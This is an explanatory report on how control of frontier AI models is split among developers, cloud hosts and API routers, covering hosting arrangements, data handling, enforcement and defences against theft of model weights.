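# Who controls a frontier AI model served through cloud partners and API routers: weight security, misuse and enforcement

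## What does it mean to control a model that runs on someone else's computers?

A frontier AI model is about as capable as the best models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train such models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) and sell access to them. Customers almost never receive the model itself. Their software sends text over the internet to a computer that runs the model and sends back an answer. That computer often belongs to a company that did not train the model, usually a large cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Other companies may forward customers' requests to the cloud.

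The developer is the company that trains a model and sets its usage policy (the rules on who may use it and for what). The host is the company or government body that operates the computers the model runs on. Google is both when it serves Gemini from its own data centres. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models often run on another company's computers, so it is not obvious who controls them.

### Why the host needs the weights

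A trained model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training software adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Storing them takes terabytes, according to a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft, so a few ordinary disks could hold them.

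Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The model's architecture is the order and layout of these operations. Because the calculation uses the weights directly, they must be in readable form on the machine that runs it, as must the prompt and the answer. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference at commercial scale.

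The model's arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs that perform many multiplications at once. Accelerators are separate from a computer's main processor, so the host copies the weights from storage into the machine and then into the accelerator's own memory. Large models may need several accelerators working together. The host cannot answer any request without loading the weights, though some hardware can shield them from the host's staff while the chips use them.

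Customers need none of this. They use an application programming interface (API), an internet address that accepts requests in a fixed format, normally with a secret key that identifies the account to bill. The API returns answers without exposing the weights. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights, which makes it feasible to protect them behind interfaces that resist copying.

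### Why developers accept outside hosts

The most obvious reason to run a model on someone else's computers is a shortage of computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that cloud providers own the data centres and GPUs on which Claude runs, and that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing purchases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans data centres of its own.

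These contracts are hard to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum payments of about $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, running into the 2030s and due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, so it would still owe the payments if it merely grew uneasy about a supplier.

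A developer that rents a cloud company's machines can choose whether to let that company sell the developer's model too. Developers allow this because many large customers have already promised a cloud provider a minimum spend, and buying the model through that provider counts toward it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* advertises this benefit. Amazon offers the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which it has sold through its cloud since July 2026 at OpenAI's own prices. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had earlier required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services, and Amazon's first offer came one day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced revised terms in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

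Some customers also face rules about where their data may go, or may buy only from providers that have passed particular audits. For customers who need coverage under FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, AWS recommends the version of Claude that AWS operates. Those audits don't cover the version that Anthropic operates and sells through AWS.

### Four kinds of control

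Control over a hosted model comes apart into four powers.

Possessing a copy of a model means having its weights in a form the holder can load and duplicate. A contract can forbid certain uses of the weights, but it cannot physically prevent them.

Operating the machines means deciding what software they run. Cloud companies do this partly through a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces for shutting services down, duplicating them or changing their security settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a control plane typically remains even when the cloud's staff cannot log in to the machines that hold the data. An operator may therefore be able to switch off a model that it cannot read.

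Seeing the traffic means being able to read prompts and answers, whether or not anyone stores them. Under zero data retention, a common arrangement for business customers, nobody keeps the text after the model has answered, but it still passes through the machines in readable form.

The last power is to refuse or stop service. It ranges from cancelling one customer's key to withdrawing a model, and several companies can hold it at once.

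Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells many developers' models, separates these powers quite sharply. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, and AWS copies it into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. The developer sees no logs, prompts or answers. AWS therefore has a copy of the model, the machines and the traffic, and it sets each customer's usage limits. The developer keeps its own copy and its usage policy, and it can attach conditions to the sale. Some developers, for example, require customers to allow human review of prompts and answers before using certain models. AWS offers a setting in which AWS does the reviewing, and it states that Bedrock does not pass content to developers today, so a developer can require review but cannot do it itself.

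Claude Platform on AWS divides these powers differently. AWS handles login and billing, while Anthropic runs the service, sets the usage limits and processes the text. Two customers who use the same model through the same cloud provider can therefore be dealing with different companies on every point that matters for enforcement. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*, a guide for start-ups, treats who operates inference as the most fundamental difference between the ways of buying Claude.

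The supplier of the machines can also stop a service without reading any of its data. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, a competing developer, under agreements whose fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Zinner found that either side can cancel after that with 90 days' written notice.

### The path of one request

Suppose a claims adjuster at an insurance firm types a question into a drafting tool made by a small software company. The software company buys access to models through OpenRouter, an API router, which is a service that forwards each request to one of several model providers. OpenRouter sends this request to Claude Platform on AWS. The adjuster and the software company are invented, but OpenRouter does use Claude Platform on AWS, and Anthropic quotes one of its engineers as a customer.

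The adjuster has an account with the software company, and their contract with that company is likely the only one they have seen. The company can read everything typed into its tool and probably adds its own instructions before sending the text on.

At the next step, the software company is the account holder. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement*, dated June 2026, requires the company to accept the terms of each model's provider before using the service and makes it solely responsible for breaking them. The company may offer the service to its own customers, but another clause forbids it to resell access or give third parties access. Presumably the company may offer a product built on the model but may not resell access alone, though the wording is open to dispute.

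By default, OpenRouter does not store the adjuster's text. It does screen requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including requests under zero data retention, and it samples a small number of prompts to compile anonymous statistics on what people use models for. It also keeps metadata such as the length of each prompt and answer. What happens to the text after that depends on the provider. OpenRouter lists some providers that do not routinely retain anything, some that may keep any request to prevent abuse, and others that store data for a set period and may train on it.

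The request then reaches AWS under OpenRouter's credentials. AWS checks them and records the charge. AWS names both itself and Anthropic as independent processors of the data, and applies its own service terms alongside Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the account holder, here OpenRouter, is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate when Anthropic asks for proof of identity or use. Unless the request carries another identifier, Anthropic would have to ask OpenRouter which company sent it, and OpenRouter would have to ask the software company about the adjuster. The chain is shorter if the software company uses its own key, which OpenRouter supports, because the AWS account then belongs to that company.

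Anthropic now runs the inference, though not necessarily on Amazon's machines. AWS cautions that data may not reside in AWS and that inference may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud". Customers can set the geographic region where processing happens. The owner of the accelerators deals with Anthropic and has no account for anyone further up the chain. During computation, its chips hold both the weights and the adjuster's question in memory. Whether the owner's staff could read either depends on the hardware and how Anthropic has set it up. The answer goes back through Anthropic, AWS, OpenRouter and the software company, all of which also handled the question.

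If OpenRouter had sent the request to Bedrock, Anthropic would not have handled it. AWS would have checked the credentials, run the model and been the only processor of the text.

Any of these companies can cut off the adjuster's access. The software company can close the adjuster's account. OpenRouter can suspend the software company, with or without notice, if it detects a violation or the model's provider reports one. Anthropic can suspend OpenRouter for what OpenRouter's users do, which would cut off every other customer who reaches the model that way. Anthropic's terms also allow it to suspend customers when one of its own vendors suspends or terminates something the service needs. OpenRouter tells its customers that each model provider "retains sole control over access" to its model. This is a fair warning that OpenRouter cannot restore access by itself, but it is wrong about the chain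 as a whole, because a provider's suppliers and resellers can also cut off access.

### Theft, misuse and distillation

Loss of control can lead to three harms, and a defence that works well against one may do nothing about another.

Theft means copying the weights. RAND explained that theft is attractive because it avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might work out from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then run the model without a usage policy or monitoring and retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and judged that at least one of them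 had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's reach.

A person can misuse a model without stealing its weights. Anyone with working access, whether they got it honestly or not, can ask for something the usage policy forbids, such as help breaking into a company's network. Securing the weights better doesn't prevent this, because the person already has a valid key. Someone has to see the request, recognise it as misuse and refuse it, which is at least possible because every request must pass through machines that some company operates. RAND left the misuse of legitimate APIs outside the scope of its study, while calling it important.

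Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The distiller sends the original model many requests and trains a new model on the answers. The new model is usually an imperfect imitation, and the original developer has no technical control over its weights. Unlike stealing the original weights, distillation requires paying for training, but it doesn't require breaking into anything. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing models, or to resell the services without approval.

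That ban is harder to enforce than a ban on writing malware. A request for malware can be recognizable on its own, but a request that feeds a distillation project may be an ordinary algebra question, suspicious only because ten thousand similar ones arrived the same week. If the sender spreads the requests over the developer's own API, two clouds and a router, each company may see only part of the pattern. Even if one company closes an account, the sender keeps the answers already collected.

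## Who holds the copy and runs the machines under each hosting arrangement?

A customer can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, from Google, from Microsoft, or from Amazon in two ways. The model's answers should be much the same on every route, but different companies may hold the weights, run the software, read the prompts and close the account depending on the route. Google does all of these things itself when it sells Gemini from its own data centres.

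Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. Marketplace revenue doesn't reliably show who ran the model, because cloud companies also sell services that Anthropic operates.

### The developer's own API on rented machines

A customer who buys directly from Anthropic contracts only with Anthropic. Other companies own the data centres, but Anthropic installs the weights, chooses the software that runs them, updates both, applies its own safety filters and closes accounts that break its usage policy.

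The names of those companies are only partly public. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, according to an amended version of its share prospectus, up from the $114.5 billion that Zinner listed. The minimums for Amazon and Microsoft are unchanged. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Smaller suppliers are harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts and counted eighteen relationships. Each side named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a network and cloud company that disclosed the relationship in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

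These contracts do not prove that Claude's weights are on every supplier's machines, because some of the capacity does not exist yet and Anthropic may use some of it for research. But an outsider cannot list every place a copy might be.

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that runs it, either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary owes quarterly fees to the chip company Broadcom and covers them with up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash. A company other than Broadcom could house, power and connect that equipment.

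OpenAI similarly runs its own API largely on other companies' machines, with Microsoft as its main supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Oracle also rents capacity to OpenAI. Such a contract makes Oracle a host, but doesn't by itself allow it to sell the model or deal with OpenAI's customers.

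### Services that the developer runs but a cloud sells

On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model while AWS handles login and billing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, signing up creates a new Anthropic organisation tied to the customer's AWS account and separate from any the customer already has with Anthropic. The customer accepts AWS's customer agreement and Anthropic's end-user licence, then accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy on Anthropic's website. Anthropic therefore has a direct contract with the customer and can enforce it without asking AWS.

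AWS still controls access. It issues the keys, and a key made in Anthropic's own console doesn't work here. For each request, AWS checks the customer's identity and sends Anthropic a signed token confirming it. AWS can block a customer by withholding the token, and Anthropic can do so by refusing the request. Because of this split, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) can work on this service for only six hours without user input before someone must authenticate again. Agents on Anthropic's own API have no such limit.

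The service's pool of computing capacity is separate from those behind Anthropic's API and Bedrock, so a customer can switch to another route if one fails. More machines presumably hold the weights as a result, but Anthropic administers those machines. Anthropic also releases new models on the service the same day as on its own API.

#### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's catalogue of AI models and tools for building with them. Anthropic and Microsoft both say that Anthropic runs Claude there, even though the option is labelled "Hosted on Azure". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor", the privacy-law term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. Microsoft uses the same words and adds that Anthropic also provides the service-level agreement,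 the promise about how reliably the service will work. Microsoft's page on data handling states that buyers will agree to Anthropic's terms, and that Microsoft's own terms cover whatever part Microsoft plays.

Until recently Microsoft did not supply the machines either. In April 2026 a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that Claude in Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure even when the customer had chosen a European region, and asked when this would change (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). Azure hosting became available at the end of June. Under that option, Azure machines receive the request, run the API and do the computation on their GPUs, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). The older option, "Hosted on Anthropic", is still available.

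Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists eighteen Claude models. All of them can run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and seven can also run on Azure. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, can run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. The reason may be timing rather than caution, since Anthropic said at the launch that it aimed to offer the same models on both eventually.

"Anthropic infrastructure" here means machines that Anthropic operates in other companies' data centres. A customer who moves from "Hosted on Azure" to "Hosted on Anthropic" might therefore be moving prompts from Microsoft's machines to Amazon's or Google's.

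When Azure hosts the model, Anthropic can read the traffic but keeps any stored prompts and answers on Microsoft's machines, including text that its safety systems have flagged for its staff to review. It sends the safety systems' scores, account identifiers and billing records to its own computers elsewhere.

As the operator, Anthropic runs the service and answers for the data, but the weights still have to be in the memory of Microsoft's GPUs. Microsoft is then in much the same position as any other company that rents machines to Anthropic, except that it also bills the customer and checks the customer's login. Microsoft could presumably cut off a customer by closing the Azure subscription, while Anthropic could do so by refusing the customer's requests.

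### Services that the cloud runs

Amazon Bedrock reverses these roles, since AWS runs its own copy of the model inside accounts that the developer cannot enter. An account here is an administrative boundary around a set of machines, storage and permissions, and only people and programs that its owner admits can act inside it. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS's own staff can access only the systems that a task requires, and only for as long as they need to, and AWS logs what they do. On Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine, software updates must also carry a verified signature before they can run.

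The boundary that protects Bedrock customers from Anthropic also prevents Anthropic from accessing the copy of the model. To replace or fix a model on Bedrock, Anthropic has to give AWS the new version and wait for AWS to install it, so new Claude models and features reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule.

Safety filters have to run wherever the model is hosted. Anthropic uses the label Covered Model for models whose capabilities bring extra rules, and its *Covered Models* applies those rules on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's usage policy and its real-time classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse, apply to all traffic. For example, when someone sends a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health to Claude Fable 5, which launched on Bedrock in June 2026, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and AWS charges the lower Opus price. Since Anthropic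 can't enter the accounts, AWS presumably runs the filter as well as both models.

The same launch made it unclear who sees the prompts. AWS required customers to turn on a setting that permits it to share their data with the developer, and warned that the data would then leave AWS's security boundary. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that stored data from Bedrock stays in AWS, and AWS says that Bedrock does not currently pass content to developers. Customers have probably agreed to more sharing than takes place. If so, AWS could begin sharing without asking them again.

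AWS and Anthropic also divide the decision about who gets a model. AWS opened Fable 5 to accounts gradually, based partly on how much they already used Bedrock. Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's limits, is available only to partners approved under a limited-access programme. Anthropic directs customers who want it to its account team.

Google's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, appears to work like Bedrock. In its documentation, as Sondre quoted it in April, Anthropic promised that it would receive no conversation data when a customer used Vertex or Bedrock, but explicitly excluded Foundry. Anthropic says that stored data stays in Google's cloud for Covered Models too. So Google runs Claude on its own machines and handles the prompts. These statements are less explicit than AWS's about whether Anthropic could reach the copy of Claude.

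#### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in the same catalogue as Claude, but on quite different terms. It classes them as "Azure Direct Models" and hosts them in its own environment, where they do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. OpenAI does not receive prompts, answers or any data that customers upload for training.

Microsoft therefore polices how customers use the models. Its software checks prompts and answers for harmful content as they pass and looks for patterns of abuse over time. When it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, by AI models first and by people if necessary. The human reviewers are Microsoft employees, who need a team manager's approval each time and can open only text that was flagged or forms part of a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Some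 large customers can get permission to opt out of storage and human review, but automated review may continue. Microsoft can slow or suspend an account where it detects serious or repeated abuse. It enforces its own code of conduct and product terms, so a stricter OpenAI usage policy would presumably not affect Azure customers until Microsoft changed its rules or filters.

Azure customers can also fine-tune some models, or train them further on their own examples. Only the customer may use the resulting model, and the customer can delete it. Microsoft stores the model encrypted except while it is deployed for inference. Azure may therefore hold many modified OpenAI models, and there is no sign that OpenAI has a copy of any of them.

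The difference between Claude and OpenAI's models in Foundry decides the purchase for some buyers. Gregor Beuster, an engineer, told InfoQ (2026) that OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved in German companies because they were native to Azure. InfoQ also pointed out that Anthropic is subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. That is a weaker reason to prefer OpenAI's models on Azure, since Microsoft is an American company too.

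### Who may keep and sell a copy

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models go beyond those in an ordinary hosting deal. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI's restructured company and access to its models and products through 2032. Neowin reports that this access includes models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work), subject to safety guardrails. The companies' joint announcement at the time listed model weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code among the items to which Microsoft keeps its rights. This is unusually clear evidence that a host has a right to the model itself, as well as permission to run it for customers.

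Microsoft also used to have exclusive rights to sell OpenAI products that customers reach through an API. This became a problem in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to a partnership with Amazon worth up to $50 billion and promised AWS exclusive distribution of OpenAI's Frontier platform for building business agents. According to EcomCrew's *Microsoft Drops Exclusive Rights to OpenAI, Clearing Path for Amazon and Google*, Microsoft responded the same day by announcing that "stateless" API calls would still run through Azure, even when they came from a partnership with another company such as Amazon. A stateless call contains everything the model needs to answer it, so the service doesn't have to remember earlier requests. On those terms, Amazon could have sold ordinary access to OpenAI's models without having a copy of them, and its customers would have been using Microsoft's machines.

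Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusivity in April 2026. Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

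The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reported that AWS launched a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day, along with the coding agent Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told Bloomberg in *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) that customers had wanted this "for a really long time". The models have been generally available there since July. AWS says its account boundary applies to all model developers on Bedrock, so OpenAI should have no access to the copy of its models there, just as Anthropic has no access to the copy of its own.

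Public accounts of Amazon's deal with OpenAI describe investment, distribution and joint development of software for agents. They don't describe a licence to the underlying technology like Microsoft's, so Amazon may be allowed to keep the models only as long as it's allowed to sell them. Oracle could now sell the models too, since the April terms allow OpenAI to use any cloud. Those terms don't specify whether Oracle would run the models itself, as AWS does, or pass requests to a service that OpenAI operates.

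Even less is public about Claude. Rijo went through the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October 2026. They include financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a credit agreement, the chip lease and two office leases, but no licence for a cloud company to host Claude. This may be because US rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including prices and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether AWS or Google may modify Claude, how many copies either may make, or whether they must delete them when the agreement ends.

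### A copy in the customer's own building

Some customers will not send their data to a cloud. For them, Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on equipment in the customer's own data centre, and offers Gemini on it. One version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to Google or the internet. Google made Gemini generally available on that version in August 2025.

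Here the customer is also the host. It has the disks that contain the weights, although Google uses encryption to keep it from reading them, and it pays to run the model but doesn't own it. Depending on the contract, the customer, Google or a partner company runs the equipment. Prompts stay in the building. On an air-gapped installation, Google can't watch for misuse from outside or install updates remotely, so someone has to bring each new version in, and the customer can decide when or whether to allow that.

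Google's contract is with the organisation that bought the system. Employees who use it are accountable to that organisation, and Google would probably never learn that an employee had broken Google's rules unless the organisation reported it.

On-premises hosting also multiplies copies faster than cloud hosting does. One cloud company can serve thousands of customers from machines it administers together, whereas every on-premises customer needs its own installation, administrators and physical security.

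### One model, several operators

The number of places that sell a model is a poor guide to the number of companies that control a copy. Claude Fable 5.2 is available in Anthropic's own apps and on Claude Platform, Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry. Anthropic operates the copies behind its apps and Claude Platform, and also those behind Foundry, because Fable on Foundry runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. AWS operates the copies on Bedrock, and Google operates those on its Agent Platform. The five places therefore have three operators, though an unknown number of companies also rent infrastructure to Anthropic. OpenAI's models also have at least three operators: OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS.

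Each additional operator slows changes. If Anthropic found that a certain wording got past Fable's filters, it could fix its own service at once, but AWS and Google would each have to install the fix before their customers were covered. How quickly they had to do so would depend on their contracts with Anthropic.

Account bans don't automatically carry over either. A company that OpenAI has banned could apply for an Azure account, where Microsoft makes the decision and OpenAI never sees the prompts.

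The terms in the table below bind the account holder. People who use a product built on the model, like the claims adjuster, normally agree only to that product's terms.

| Arrangement | Where the copy runs | Who operates the service | Who handles the prompts | Who can cut off a customer | Whose terms the account holder accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or OpenAI's models, bought from the developer | Mostly machines the developer rents | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's |
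| Claude Platform on AWS | Machines Anthropic operates, not necessarily Amazon's | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS handles login and billing data | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic's and AWS's |
| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Microsoft's machines | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and presumably Microsoft | Anthropic's; Microsoft's for its own part |
| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Machines Anthropic operates | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and presumably Microsoft | Anthropic's; Microsoft's for its own part |
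| Claude or OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Accounts AWS owns | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS's, plus the developer's conditions |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Google's machines | Google | Google | Google | Google's, plus Anthropic's conditions |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft's machines | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer's building | The customer, Google or a partner | The customer, and any operator it hires | The customer, for its own users | Google's contract with the customer |

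## How could weights be stolen from a host, and what makes theft slow or costly?

Every company that runs a copy of a model has to protect it, and a thief needs to get past only one of them. Most of the terms used in later work on this problem come from RAND's 2024 study.

### Ways in, and who can use them

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It interviewed experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and looked for real cases of each method they described. The vectors include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, finding a forgotten backup, tampering with a supplier's product, breaking into a building and bribing an employee. The list also includes distillation, although that doesn't involve taking the weights themselves.

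Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The experts rated how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND stressed that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since even flawless software does not help if someone can bribe the person who holds the keys.

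RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and matched each class with a security level. These levels fit developers' published safety policies, which often name the attackers that a model should be secure against.

| Level | What it should withstand | Some of the measures it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, an ordinary cloud data centre |
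| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, tests by outside security firms |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central storage sites, machines not shared with other organisations, software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Confidential computing (hardware that isolates data from the machine's own operator), hardware limits on output, four independent layers of defence |
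| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A fully isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers of defence |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable in 2024.

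Few thefts of weights are publicly known. Besides the Meta and Mistral leaks, RAND had found no case by mid-2024 of a leading model being leaked or stolen from its developer, and none of its examples shows anyone taking a frontier model from a cloud host. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that hosts are secure, because state-backed intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Several national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't notice anything missing.

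### What an outside host changes

The clearest change is that there are more copies. RAND lists less secure additional copies as an attack vector of their own, citing a breach in which attackers got Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems. At SL3, weights should sit in a small number of central locations, and every new full copy should need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Hosting raises this risk, and a new operator raises it more than a new machine does, because it brings a separate set of defences that could fail. If each of three operators had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be almost 3%. (The 1% is invented, since nobody has published a real figure.)

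Each host also has its own administrators. For SL3, RAND proposed that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights and at most 50 should have direct access to them, even on an isolated network. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. A developer can enforce such a limit on its own staff, but it can't vet a cloud company's engineers or watch for signs that someone is pressuring them. Recruiters can also win over insiders more easily by lying about who they work for and choosing a story that suits the employee's beliefs. Hosting therefore raises the insider risk, but it does so less if the host's software gives its staff no way to log in to the machines. AWS aims for roughly this on Bedrock. Bedrock also shuts out the developer's employees, though a dishonest one could still target the developer's own copies.

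Shared management software is probably the most distinctive risk of a large cloud, because one flaw in it can expose many customers at once, however careful they are. RAND cites ChaosDB, a set of attacks on Microsoft's Azure that allowed the remote takeover of customers' accounts. In another case, Storm-0558, attackers obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens, and got into the Outlook accounts of dozens of organisations. Sharing chips is also a risk. A flaw published in January 2024 let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights off any machine that other organisations use. A frontier model presumably takes up the whole of each accelerator it runs on anyway, so sharing the management software is likely to matter more than sharing the chips.

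A good host helps most with physical security. A standard cloud provider's data centres meet RAND's physical requirements for SL2 without further work, while a rented room may not. Thieves once overpowered the guard at a Chicago data facility and took servers, in the facility's fourth break-in in two years. A large cloud offers less protection against a government, and offering a model in more countries exposes it to more governments. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

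A copy of the weights in a customer's own building is even harder to protect, because the customer can work on the equipment undisturbed. Encryption helps, but skilled attackers have recovered keys by freezing memory chips and have used lasers to make processors malfunction.

Attackers could also reach the weights through the host's suppliers. In 2022 attackers breached Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, and from there reached 366 companies. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could access the weights should be as secure as the developer. Hosting makes that harder to check, since the developer would need to know about the host's vendors and those vendors' suppliers. A developer with its own data centre would still have to buy chips, firmware and cooling, so only part of this risk comes from hosting.

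### Is a large cloud safer than a young developer?

A small company's weights are probably safer with a large cloud provider than on its own systems. A start-up with a handful of security staff can't easily match the provider's guards, logging and round-the-clock response. RAND advised organisations with modest security budgets to rely on established platforms, because security tools they build themselves are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. Only very well-resourced organisations are likely to gain from adding custom defences.

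Many cloud breaches also start with the customer's own poor security. Google Cloud reported that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts. A developer that rents machines and runs them carelessly gets little benefit from the provider's skill at security. In this respect, weights may be safer on a service like Bedrock, where the cloud company administers the copy of the model, than on rented machines that the developer runs.

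But the large cloud providers have been breached too. RAND names Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained Microsoft source code.

The argument for the cloud supports moving a developer's only copy of the weights there, but not adding a second or third operator. The developer keeps its own copies, so each added operator creates another target, however well each company defends its copies.

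An ordinary cloud account also doesn't get a developer past SL2. For SL3, RAND called for a network dedicated to sensitive data. It gave AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, as an example that would qualify and standard AWS as one that wouldn't. It also said no third-party service should have access to the weights, which rules out Bedrock if read literally. A looser reading would let AWS count as a supplier whose security matches the developer's, but someone would have to verify that it does.

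### What the highest level would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has started turning the top level into a specification. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to a US government catalogue of security measures. Security staff at AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, helped with the draft but don't necessarily endorse it.

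They consider an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They cite no theft of frontier weights and argue instead from what a state would gain from a model that could automate AI research.

The draft concentrates on measures that developers must start years in advance, so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029:

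- Buildings need sealed, windowless rooms shielded against radio leakage, with interlocking double doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
- Accelerators must be able to block the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, and must run only code with a valid signature. Engineers have to design these features in before a chip goes into production, so developers need to approach chipmakers early. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection.
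- Staff need vetting in five tiers, with repeat checks every 13 months at the top. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can do this well enough without a government's help.

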